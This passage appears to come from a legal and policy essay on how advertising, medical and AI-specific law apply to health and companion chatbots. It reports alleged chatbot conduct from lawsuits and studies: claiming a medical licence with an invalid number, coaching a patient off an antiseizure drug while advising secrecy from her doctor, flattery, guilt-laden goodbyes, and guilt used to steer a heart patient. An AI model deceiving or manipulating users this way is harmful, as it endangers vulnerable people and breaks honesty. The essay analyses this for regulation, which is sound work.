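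The suit supports the case for existing law in one respect, its speed. Kris Kobach, the Kansas attorney general, complained that Congress had more than 150 bills on the subject and that most had not even had a committee vote, whereas Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act was ready to use. The act forbids deception and unfair practices in selling or advertising goods and services. The state can usually get an injunction without proving that anyone relied on a false claim or that the company meant to deceive. Florida had gone further in June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida also sued for negligence and product liability, which concern the product as well as its description.

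Iowa's strongest claim is that OpenAI wrongly described ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, but winning it would change the conversations themselves least, because the company could comply by changing the description. The complaint about feigned compassion would be a much harder test of the law. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) quotes a statement in which Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". To win this claim, Iowa would have to persuade a court that a caring tone can itself be deceptive or unfair in connection with a sale. That would be easier to argue for a 13-year-old than for an adult, since many users know that a chatbot doesn't care about them and value its replies anyway. A win would extend consumer law to much of what happened to the sleepless woman before the supplement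 came up, while a loss on this point alone would suggest that lawmakers have to write the rule themselves.

### The free-speech objection

Any new American rule must also comply with the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has protected truthful advertising since 1976, when it struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may freely prohibit advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict other advertising, it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and limits no more speech than necessary. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the court struck down a ban on advertising drugs that pharmacists mix to order. It rejected the argument that the ban was justified because people would make bad decisions if they received truthful information.

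A state might ban chatbots from recommending any sponsored health product to a user in distress. Protecting health is a substantial interest, but a company would argue that a label would protect users with less restriction on speech. The state could answer that AI labels did little to weaken persuasion in experiments, but those labels didn't name a sponsor, so a court might want better evidence. The state could also cite OpenAI's practice of keeping ads out of such conversations, which suggests the ban is workable. A law that only required the chatbot to disclose the payment would be much more likely to survive a challenge, because courts are more lenient about requiring advertisers to state plain facts.

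The government has a weaker legal case for regulating chatbots outside advertising. A law against flattering lonely users would regulate what a chatbot writes when it isn't selling anything, and American courts normally apply their strictest test to laws that single out speech for its content. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her son's suicide, the company raised a free-speech defence, arguing that its users had a right to receive what its chatbot wrote. The judge let the case continue and was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. American law may therefore allow more regulation of paid recommendations than of chatbots that keep people talking for their company's benefit, even though keeping people talking could do more harm.

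The objection is strong against rules on tone, because a state that could punish a chatbot for being too comforting about sleep could also punish one for being too comforting about abortion. It is much weaker against rules on hidden sponsorship. The Supreme Court protected advertising largely because consumers benefit from the information, and a woman who doesn't know that the manufacturer paid for her chatbot's advice lacks information she needs.

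## How the rules of medical communication compare

A doctor who recommended a sleep supplement because the manufacturer was paying her would break rules that don't apply to an advertiser. Courts and professional bodies developed those rules because patients are often ill or frightened, know less than the clinician, and can be seriously harmed by bad advice. Many people who ask a chatbot about their health are in the same position. But the rules were written for advice given by a person. When an AI system gives it, some of the duties fall on a hospital or a nurse, and others may not fall on anyone.

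### What a clinician must tell a patient

Jerry Canterbury was 19 when William Spence, a surgeon in Washington, operated on his back without mentioning that about 1% of such operations led to paralysis. After the operation and a fall from his hospital bed, Canterbury became paralysed from the waist down, and he never fully recovered. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely think it significant. Before then, courts had usually judged doctors by what other doctors disclosed, and American states still differ over which test to use.

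The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he has cerebral palsy. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about significant risks and any reasonable alternative or variant treatment. The duty also covers risks that the doctor should know the particular patient would care about. Overwhelming a patient with technical detail doesn't satisfy the duty.

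Taking the diuretic earlier is a variant of the treatment that almost anyone getting up three times a night would want to hear about, and this man has particular reason to care about the risk of falling in the dark. A doctor who left out both to keep him on the tablet would repeat the obstetrician's mistake. The man also needs to know what may happen if he stops taking the tablet. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the risks of refusing a recommended test. The patient in that case had repeatedly put off a smear test and died of cervical cancer.

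A clinician can't necessarily delegate the duty to inform a patient to a machine. In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a surgeon had to inform the patient himself and couldn't rely on what his physician assistant had told her. State lawmakers changed the rule in 2021, but only to let doctors delegate the task to other qualified practitioners. A surgeon there could still let a patient practise her questions on a chatbot, but would be unwise to count its explanation as the legal disclosure.

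### Undue influence and loyalty

A patient's consent or refusal is not legally valid if someone else has overborne their will. In the English case *Re T* (1992), a pregnant woman refused a blood transfusion after a car accident. She had just spent time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and staff had wrongly led her to think good substitutes for blood existed. The Court of Appeal held that doctors could disregard the refusal. Lord Donaldson wrote that strong persuasion is acceptable as long as the decision remains the patient's own, but that tired, depressed or suffering patients are less able to resist it, especially from someone close to them.

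This legal limit is looser than most of the ethical ones discussed earlier. A caller that mentioned the granddaughter's wedding twice would probably not have overborne the man's will in the court's sense, though his exhaustion would support his case. The rule also works by cancelling a decision, so it protects a woman who needs blood tonight better than a man who has already swallowed the tablet.

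Professional codes require more. The American Medical Association's principles require physicians to put their responsibility to a patient first while caring for that patient, and its code forbids physicians to put their own financial interests above patients' welfare. Courts have turned part of this into law. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used a leukaemia patient's tissue to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any research or economic interest that could affect their medical judgment. A doctor would therefore have to tell the man about a supplement sponsor before he agreed to anything, and the code might still forbid the recommendation.

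### Licences, records and liability

Because doctors are licensed, patients don't have to test a doctor's knowledge themselves. Gretchen Chapman, a decision-making researcher quoted in ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* (2026), points out that people who can't check someone's expertise rely on signs such as titles, technical language and confidence, and that AI systems can easily imitate these. A licence is a better sign because a board can verify it and take it away.

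Licensing suits present AI systems badly because a developer may replace a model within a month of its assessment, whereas a doctor remains the same person after passing her exams. Bills in Idaho and Iowa would have licensed the systems themselves, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). A Board of Autonomous Medical Practice would have set tiers based on how independently a system worked, and companies could have started on a two-year provisional licence under state supervision. Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills.

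Clinicians must also keep records, so that the next clinician knows what happened and a patient can prove what went wrong. AI could easily do this better than people, because the deployer can keep every word. The harder questions are who sees those records and who protects them. American health privacy law generally covers only health providers, insurers and their contractors, so many consumer chatbots fall outside it. Liu warns in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that users may take a sympathetic tone as a sign that what they say is legally confidential.

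A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent practitioner, and thereby caused an injury. The duty normally comes from the doctor-patient relationship. If a chatbot gives the advice, the patient may have trouble showing that such a relationship existed.

### The heart-failure call from a hospital, an insurer and an app

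Suppose the man gets the same call, word for word, from three organisations in the United States. The table shows who would probably carry each duty.

| Duty | Hospital's caller | Health insurer's caller | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain risks and alternatives | The clinician treating him | His own doctor, who may not know about the call | Probably nobody |
| Put his interests first | The clinician | Nobody on the call | Nobody, unless the company promises to |
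| Hold a licence | The clinician and the hospital | Any nurse or doctor who supervises the calls | Nobody |
| Keep records and confidences | The hospital | The insurer | The company, under its own policy and general privacy law |
| Pay for negligent harm | The hospital, and perhaps the developer | The insurer or developer, if a court allows the claim | The company or developer, if a court allows the claim |

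A supervising clinician can answer only for what she can know, so the hospital's column is less reassuring than it looks. She can read the transcripts, phone the patient about an earlier dose and correct a mistake, but she can't find out whether training has taught the model to use guilt. The developer can, so the developer should have the duty to test for it, while the hospital should check how the model behaves under the hospital's own instructions. If the hospital sends one nurse the transcripts of 500 calls a day and she has time to read 20, it has made her responsible for calls she can't review.

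Developers may also try to shift blame onto the clinician. A California bill, AB 2575, would stop AI companies from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system broke the chain of causation. Manatt Health counted about 20 state bills on AI liability in the first half of 2026, none of which had passed. Utah has since drafted another.

An insurer has a financial interest in keeping the man out of hospital, which usually suits him too. Their interests conflict when his swollen legs mean he needs an expensive admission and a soothing call would save the insurer money. He might find it hard to sue over such a call. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that federal law on employee benefits blocked state-law claims against insurers over their coverage decisions, including one by a man who suffered internal bleeding after taking a cheaper painkiller than his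 doctor had prescribed. Telling someone to stay on a tablet isn't a coverage decision, but an insurer might argue that the call was part of running the plan.

Perhaps nobody at a consumer health app owes a medical duty to the patients who use it, but a court could create one. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a doctor could owe a duty to a woman he had never met, because he could foresee that a nurse would rely on the advice he gave about her by phone. An app company that invites heart patients to describe their symptoms can foresee their reliance at least as easily. But extending the ruling to a company that has no doctor involved would be a considerable step.

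### When a chatbot is a medical device

Device law can also apply to the app, because it regulates the product and doesn't depend on a relationship. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exemption applies. The same language model can therefore be a device in one product and not in another. An automated hospital caller that judges whether a patient's breathlessness is dangerous is probably a device, while a general-purpose chatbot probably isn't, even if many people ask it about breathlessness.

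A notice that replies are "not medical advice" helps a company argue that it never intended medical use, but it doesn't settle the matter. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the FDA can establish intended use from a product's design, advertising and distribution, and from statements about it. A company that prints the notice and then advertises how well its chatbot interprets blood tests gives the agency evidence that it did intend medical use. The European Union's definition relies more on the manufacturer's labels, instructions and promotional material, so a notice consistent with those materials may protect a company better there.

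Two American exemptions are narrower than they sound. One covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, but only if it is unrelated to treating a disease, so advice on a diuretic doesn't qualify. The other covers software that supports clinical decisions, but only if health professionals use it. Software for patients is excluded, presumably because patients are less able to spot a bad recommendation.

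The FDA has the power to regulate many patient-facing chatbots but has so far been reluctant to use it. When it consulted its digital health advisory committee about generative AI for mental health in November 2025, it had not authorised any such device. In January 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that software that simply provides information didn't need FDA regulation. Cooley noted in June that enforcement had come mostly from state attorneys general, which it attributed to timing and resources, and warned companies not to treat the FDA's inaction as a settled position.

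This rewards companies for being vague. A company has to seek authorisation if it sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but companies whose general chatbots regularly talk to depressed people have not had to. Woebot Health closed its mental health app in 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Its former users could still turn to general chatbots, which had not met any of those requirements.

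Authorisation also wouldn't cover everything a clinician owes patients. The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, so it might authorise an AI caller that used guilt to keep patients taking their tablets.

### Laws against AI clinicians and AI therapy

Some states have used their power to license professionals to address the problem. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies existing rules on medical titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. It also forbids wording, in advertising or in the system's replies, that implies a licensed human is providing care. Delaware has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "registered nurse" and from practising medicine, according to Cooley. Six other states passed laws in 2026 that bar chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers.

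A ban on false titles does not deprive patients of anything useful, because nobody benefits from an invented licence. But it does little to control what the chatbot advises. The hospital's caller could obey AB 489 by introducing itself as an AI and still not mention the risk of falling.

Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which lets only licensed professionals offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for administration and, with the patient's consent, for support such as analysing session records, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. Newsday reported that fines run up to $10,000 in Illinois and up to $15,000 in Nevada, which had passed a similar law earlier that year.

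By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The count is slightly too high. Tennessee's law prohibits AI systems that claim to be qualified mental health professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026), which is closer to California's rule than to a ban on therapy. Vermont lets professionals use AI if they review and approve the service, and Colorado won't let insurers pay for psychotherapy that an AI system performs. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots that disclose what they are.

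Maine and Colorado also require therapists to get a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. From January 2027, Arizona will require behavioural health professionals to document informed consent before providing any service that involves AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026). These laws cover patients whose therapists use AI, so they don't help people who have no therapist.

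Whether a ban applies depends heavily on what a company calls its product. The chatbot company Earkick at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it after users did, so that its app would appear in searches, and later dropped therapy and medical terms again. Newsday reported that the company found the Illinois law "very muddy" and had not limited access there. The bans may not cover a general chatbot that never mentions therapy, even if it has the same conversations. They could therefore remove the few products that have been through clinical trials and leave people with ones that haven't.

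Companies may challenge such laws as restrictions on speech, since therapy consists largely of talking. An August 2026 ruling helps the states. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a local licence before treating patients there by video or phone. The court reasoned that the requirement belongs to a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine. But a chatbot, unlike those doctors, can't apply for a licence, so the same requirement amounts to a ban, and a court might want a stronger reason for it.

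### Three lawsuits

Pennsylvania is testing whether an older licensing law covers chatbots. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched for "psychiatry", chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor, and told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot raised the possibility of depression and, when he asked whether it could assess him for medication, allegedly replied, "It's within my remit as a Doctor." When he asked about a Pennsylvania licence, it claimed to have one and gave an invalid number.

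The company argues that its characters are fictional and that notices in the chat tell users so. This argument has some force for people who came to play a game, and the investigator did ask leading questions. But Pennsylvania's law forbids presenting oneself as a doctor whether or not anyone is hurt, so the state doesn't need to find a user who was fooled. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that characters on five other sites, including Replika, produced false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist asked, as Emilie did.

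The suit could also help decide whether the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what users post covers chatbots (Lewistown Sentinel, 2026). A user may have written Emilie's description, but presumably no user wrote the licence number. The model produced it during the conversation, so it is hard to treat as someone else's post. By the summer, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

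The other two are the suits against OpenAI mentioned earlier. Both concern injuries, and neither depends mainly on a false credential. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, at first advised him to see a doctor about a numb thigh, but included fewer such warnings as the conversations went on. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder and told him to rest in a recliner. When he asked about tenderness in his groin in July 2025, it allegedly replied that this was probably "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

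Winters claims that OpenAI sold a defective product, failed to warn him and practised medicine without a licence. He also relies on AB 489, but this is one of his weaker arguments because the law took effect nearly six months after his injury. He argues that ChatGPT implied it had a licence by sounding like a doctor and drawing on his medical history, but the law concerns implying that a licensed human is providing the care. If confident medical language were enough to break the law, most health websites would be breaking it. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't designed to substitute for a healthcare provider, according to CBS News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026).

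The family of Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman with epilepsy, sued in October. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) describes their allegations. Wan was losing her job and feared that problems with her memory and speech would stop her from finding another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. It allegedly wrote a schedule for coming off the drug in about 25 days, later sped it up, described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. In the chat logs, she raised concerns about the withdrawal at least 158 times, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to doctors.

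The drug's official label describes withdrawal over at least two weeks, so the schedule's length may not be the most serious problem. A neurologist would first have asked whether Wan should stop at all and considered another drug, then examined her when the seizures came. If the allegations are true, the system did none of this but gave her what looked like a treatment plan. The family still has to prove that the system contributed to her death, because people who take their medicine also die this way, though less often when their seizures are controlled.

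Both suits could fail on the licensing claim but still succeed on negligence or product liability. Those claims depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care and whether its product was defective, and a court can decide them without ruling on whether software can practise medicine.

### A legal duty of loyalty

Some scholars would impose a duty of loyalty directly on companies whose systems advise people. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016) that companies that invite people to trust them with personal information should have some of the same duties as doctors and lawyers. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied a similar idea to AI in "AI Loyalty" (2020), proposing that developers design systems to minimise conflicts of interest with users and disclose any that remain.

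The duty would fill the gap that advertising law leaves. It would cover the sponsored supplement, even if labeled, when something else was more likely to help, and the companion that kept a sleepless woman talking until five in the morning to raise usage figures. A court could look at what the company rewarded in training, what instructions it gave the system and which results it measured, without having to decide whether a caring tone is a false statement.

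Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019) that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' whenever the business depends on advertising or attention. This shows that a duty of loyalty to users would be costly for such businesses, but not that it is impossible. Doctors at hospitals owned by shareholders still owe loyalty to their patients, because the law limits how the hospital may make money from patients. The objection is stronger against a vague duty that companies could satisfy with a new privacy policy. A useful duty would have to forbid specific conduct, such as taking payment for a recommendation or rewarding a model for prolonging conversations with distressed users, and users shouldn't be able to waive it in the terms of service.

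The duty of loyalty must also specify what the company has to be loyal to. If it is the man's health, the duty could justify pressing him to take his tablet after he has refused. Medical law avoids this by also requiring doctors to respect a competent patient's decision, and a duty for AI would need the same limit.

A duty of loyalty wouldn't be enough in a case like Wan's. OpenAI had nothing to gain from her stopping lamotrigine, and a system can serve only the user's interests and still be dangerously wrong. A duty of reasonable care would have to cover such errors.

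### People who have no doctor

The main objection to clinical duties is that they would take advice away from people who can't get it elsewhere. Winters asks the court to make OpenAI build in refusals to questions about diagnosis and treatment that users couldn't get around. Under such an order, ChatGPT would refuse to tell a man who couldn't afford a doctor whether an earlier dose might let him sleep. The NOHARM results suggested that getting no advice can be more dangerous than getting flawed advice. According to the complaint, Winters himself turned to ChatGPT after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms.

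This is a good argument against blanket refusals and against requiring a licensed human behind every answer, but a poor one against the other duties. A company can stop its chatbot from inventing credentials, hiding a sponsor or advising secrecy from a doctor without refusing any honest questions. People without a doctor need these protections most, because nobody else will catch the mistake. Liability is harder, because a company that had to pay for every injury might withdraw free health answers. A standard of reasonable care is less likely to have that effect, because it would penalise a company for failing to test or correct its system rather than for every wrong answer.

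California already has this kind of compromise for human practitioners. It lets unlicensed practitioners, such as herbalists, offer health services if they tell clients in writing that they aren't licensed and avoid certain dangerous acts. They may not recommend stopping a prescribed medicine, or knowingly diagnose and treat someone in a way that risks serious harm. Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI doesn't qualify for this exemption, but lawmakers could write a similar one for chatbots. The man could then ask what his diuretic does, what swelling in his legs means and whether people sometimes take the drug in the morning. If he asked for help stopping it, the chatbot would have to refer him to a pharmacist or nurse.

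The rule would need an exception for emergencies. Lamotrigine can cause a rash that is occasionally fatal, and a person who develops one may have to stop the drug at once. A chatbot that could only tell her to keep taking her tablets would endanger her, so the rule would have to let it send her to emergency care and tell her why.

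## Rules written for AI systems, and what they leave out

Advertising law applies to a chatbot when it helps to sell something, and medical law mostly applies when a clinician is responsible for its use. Lawmakers have also begun to write rules specifically for AI systems. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some kinds of manipulation and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Other rules cover companion apps or liability for injuries, and developers set rules for their own models.

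### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain AI practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a practice breaks the ban on manipulation only if it meets four conditions. Suppose the hospital that phones the man with heart failure is in the EU, and its caller brings up his granddaughter's wedding whenever he mentions his broken sleep.

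The ban's first condition is that someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. The hospital uses one that a developer supplied, so the ban can apply to both the hospital and the developer.

The system must also use a subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" technique. The lie that a cardiologist had just read his notes would be deceptive. The wedding is less clear, but the guidelines call a technique manipulative if it is designed to influence people, or objectively aims to, in a way that undermines their autonomy. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, because the ban also protects people who notice it but can't resist it. Here European law is closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues. Nobody has to intend the manipulation either. The Commission's examples include a model that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learns them because they earn high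 scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The hospital couldn't defend itself just by showing that nobody wrote the wedding into the instructions. It would do better to argue that the behaviour was incidental and that the developer had taken proper precautions.

Third, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made. For the Commission, making an informed decision includes knowing the options and their risks. The man doesn't know that he could take the tablet earlier, and guilt has stopped him from talking about his nights, so his ability to decide is probably impaired. It is harder to show that he would have decided differently. If he would have kept taking the tablet after an honest conversation, the guilt trip didn't change his decision. Tarsney's definition of manipulation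 has the same gap. However, an authority doesn't have to prove that this patient would have decided differently. It can ask whether the technique is likely to change an average patient's decision in this way.

**Significant harm** is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injuries count, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't, so a broken hip would qualify and a few weeks of bad sleep probably wouldn't. If the man stays well, he has not suffered significant harm.

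The ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely but hasn't happened yet, so an authority could look at all the hospital's patients together. Suppose guilt keeps 1,000 people on a diuretic they would have stopped, and as a result 150 of them avoid going back into hospital and ten break a hip on the way to the toilet at night. Each broken hip is a significant harm, but the hospital would point to the 150 people who avoided readmission. It could also cite one of the Commission's own examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make people stop smoking. That chatbot is outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term benefit to health outweighs it. The hospital would have a respectable argument, but it might still lose because a broken hip is much worse than a craving for cigarettes.

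The smoking example is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same guidelines, where the Commission allows subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the clinician follows medical standards and gets the patient's explicit consent. The Commission doesn't mention consent in the smoking example, but a smoker who never agreed to subliminal messages could fairly complain about them even after quitting.

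In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban requires outcome harm, not just process harm. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so large, and without a harm threshold the ban might cover every fitness app that sends repeated reminders. A smaller penalty for process harm would also solve that problem. European consumer law already applies without a threshold of significant harm, but it covers only commercial practices, and a public hospital's follow-up call may not be one. A manipulative call that benefits patients on average could therefore be legal under both the ban and consumer law.

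A second prohibition covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires significant harm, but it doesn't require the system to impair an informed decision, which makes it easier to apply to a 70-year-old whose heart failure may count as a disability. Loneliness isn't on the list because anyone can be lonely, although the Commission accepts that exploiting it may fall under the first prohibition. The Commission's examples of serious psychological harm include a companion app that makes users so dependent that they risk suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover an app that is merely more engaging because it seems human, and it probably doesn't cover one that delays a goodbye by 80 seconds.

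Ordinary mistakes are mostly outside it too. The reassurance that Scott Winters says ChatGPT gave him, for example, may not have involved any manipulative technique. The Commission says that a system that incidentally makes things up may not be deceptive in the Act's sense, especially if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. It is less lenient when companies intend or deploy a system for health uses.

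### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required developers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission (2026) says this is meant to help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust.

The Commission's guidelines are fairly strict about how an AI system discloses what it is. On a phone call, it must say at the start that it is an AI. A tone, the word "assistant" or a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. One notice will usually do, but the Commission expects reminders where people could easily be misled or become attached, and gives health advice and AI companions as examples. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. That would help the woman with dementia who takes her nightly caller for an old friend, at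 least until she forgets again. Developers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the system is an AI, but not if its users could include children, older people or others to whom this may be less obvious.

AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks for someone, should also disclose whom they are acting for. The man would then learn that the caller is acting for the hospital, but not that the hospital has instructed it to keep him taking his tablets.

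The duty to disclose AI use doesn't cover a message that an AI drafts and a person properly reviews and sends. Under this rule, a peer-support service like Koko could therefore let volunteers review and send AI-written sympathy without telling anyone.

Disclosure corrects one false belief, that the user is talking to a person. Most people who over-trust a chatbot already know it isn't a person, because they opened the app themselves. They over-trust it because they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, or because they don't know whose interests it serves, and telling them it is an AI solves neither problem. The experiments described earlier fit this, since AI labels made sympathy seem less empathetic but had little effect on persuasion. Article 50 is a good rule against impersonation, but the Commission expects too much of it as a remedy for over-reliance.

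### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The Act's more demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These duties include managing risks, keeping records, providing human oversight and reaching a suitable level of accuracy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July, days before many of these duties were due to start.

| Applies from | Rule |
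|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to disclose that a system is an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two later dates, and the National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the last group. If the hospital's AI caller is a high-risk device, the AI Act won't require anyone to oversee it until August 2028, although device law applies in the meantime. A general chatbot or companion app may never count as high-risk, even if many people ask it about heart problems.

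### Attached and distressed users

New York and California have laws on AI companions, which both states define by the kind of relationship a system can simulate. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, Senate Bill 243, in January 2026. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The table compares the two laws as enacted with that draft.

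| | New York | California | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | At the start and every three hours | At the start if users could mistake it for a person, and every three hours for known minors | At first use and on signs of dependence, with a prompt to take a break after two hours |
| Suicide risk | Detect it and refer the user to crisis services | Have a published protocol and refer the user to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation if the user explicitly mentions suicide |
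| Leaving | No specific rule | No specific rule | The service must not obstruct a user who wants to leave |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Regulators |

The timed reminders fit poorly with what researchers have found about dependence. The daily sessions in Kirk and colleagues' four-week experiment were far too short to set off a three-hour timer, and in the study of young adults mentioned earlier, feeling dependent wasn't associated with session length. A widower who talks to his companion for 20 minutes every night, and has stopped ringing his friends, would get New York's notice at the start of each call and nothing about his friends. Reminding an isolated person at a bad moment that nobody is there could also do harm. I have found no trial of these reminders on people who are already attached.

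The rules on suicide risk are weak on what happens after a system detects it. A referral can be a helpline number that a frightened person has already decided not to ring. Having a human join the conversation is better, but expensive. By OpenAI's figures, more than 1.3 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. Giving each of them 20 minutes would take about 450,000 hours a week, or more than 11,000 full-time staff. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, but a small companion app might block the subject or shut down.

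The most useful rule on leaving is in China's draft, which requires a service to stop when the user asks to leave. This would rule out the "one more thing" replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) targets similar tactics used on minors, including responding to a goodbye with simulated loneliness or guilt. The users who kept chatting in the experiment were adults, so there is little reason to limit such a rule to children. Such a rule also doesn't require proof of significant harm, unlike Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

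Other parts of China's draft are harder to accept. Noticing that users have become dependent requires assessing them in ways that could also help a company sell to lonely people. The draft also forbids services from simulating an older user's relatives. This protects a confused widow who might mistake a simulation for her husband, but it also prevents a competent widow from using one if she understands what it is and wants it.

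Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to identify advertisements and disclose sponsors, and it bars companies from using what a person types to choose which product to advertise. A woman who asks a chatbot for help with sleeplessness would benefit from both rules, but only if the chatbot counted as a mental health chatbot.

Congress may limit what states can do. Manatt Health reports that a draft of the Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would override state laws on the development of AI models. Its effect on a rule about goodbyes could depend on whether a court saw that rule as governing how the model is built or how the app is run.

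### Utah's draft on clinical AI

None of these laws settles who pays when an AI system in a clinic injures a patient. According to Tanatarova, a draft bill that Utah published in November 2026 would establish when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations can be legally responsible for AI errors, and would require providers to tell patients when they use certain AI systems.

Utah has some practical reason to decide who is liable for an AI system's mistakes. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a pilot the state began in January 2026, in which Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state's AI policy office can adjust existing rules for a particular product during a limited, supervised period, and it recommends changes to the law based on what it learns (Utah Office of Artificial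 Intelligence Policy, *Frequently Asked Questions*). This is a sensible way to write a liability rule, because the office can see who was able to prevent a mistake.

A fair rule would divide responsibility among the developer, hospital and nurse according to what each controls, as suggested earlier for the heart-failure call. But like Article 5, any rule about injuries would leave out patients who were manipulated but stayed well.

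### Developers' own rules

Developers can forbid things that the law allows. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, whether or not it causes harm. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Under these rules, a hospital that built its caller on Claude couldn't instruct it to use guilt, even if that helped patients.

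OpenAI's Model Spec leaves more to interpretation. A 2025 version prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. But keeping the man on his tablet is the hospital's agenda, so that rule may not cover it. Under the October 2026 version, his protection depends on the limits OpenAI sets on deployers' instructions.

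A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released an update that flattered users. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI can also change its rules, as it did when it loosened its limits on health advertising.

Testing before release is therefore at least as important as the rules. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models must now address the risk of harmful manipulation. The experiments described earlier suggest that a good test needs to include long conversations and measure effects on people as well as what the model writes.

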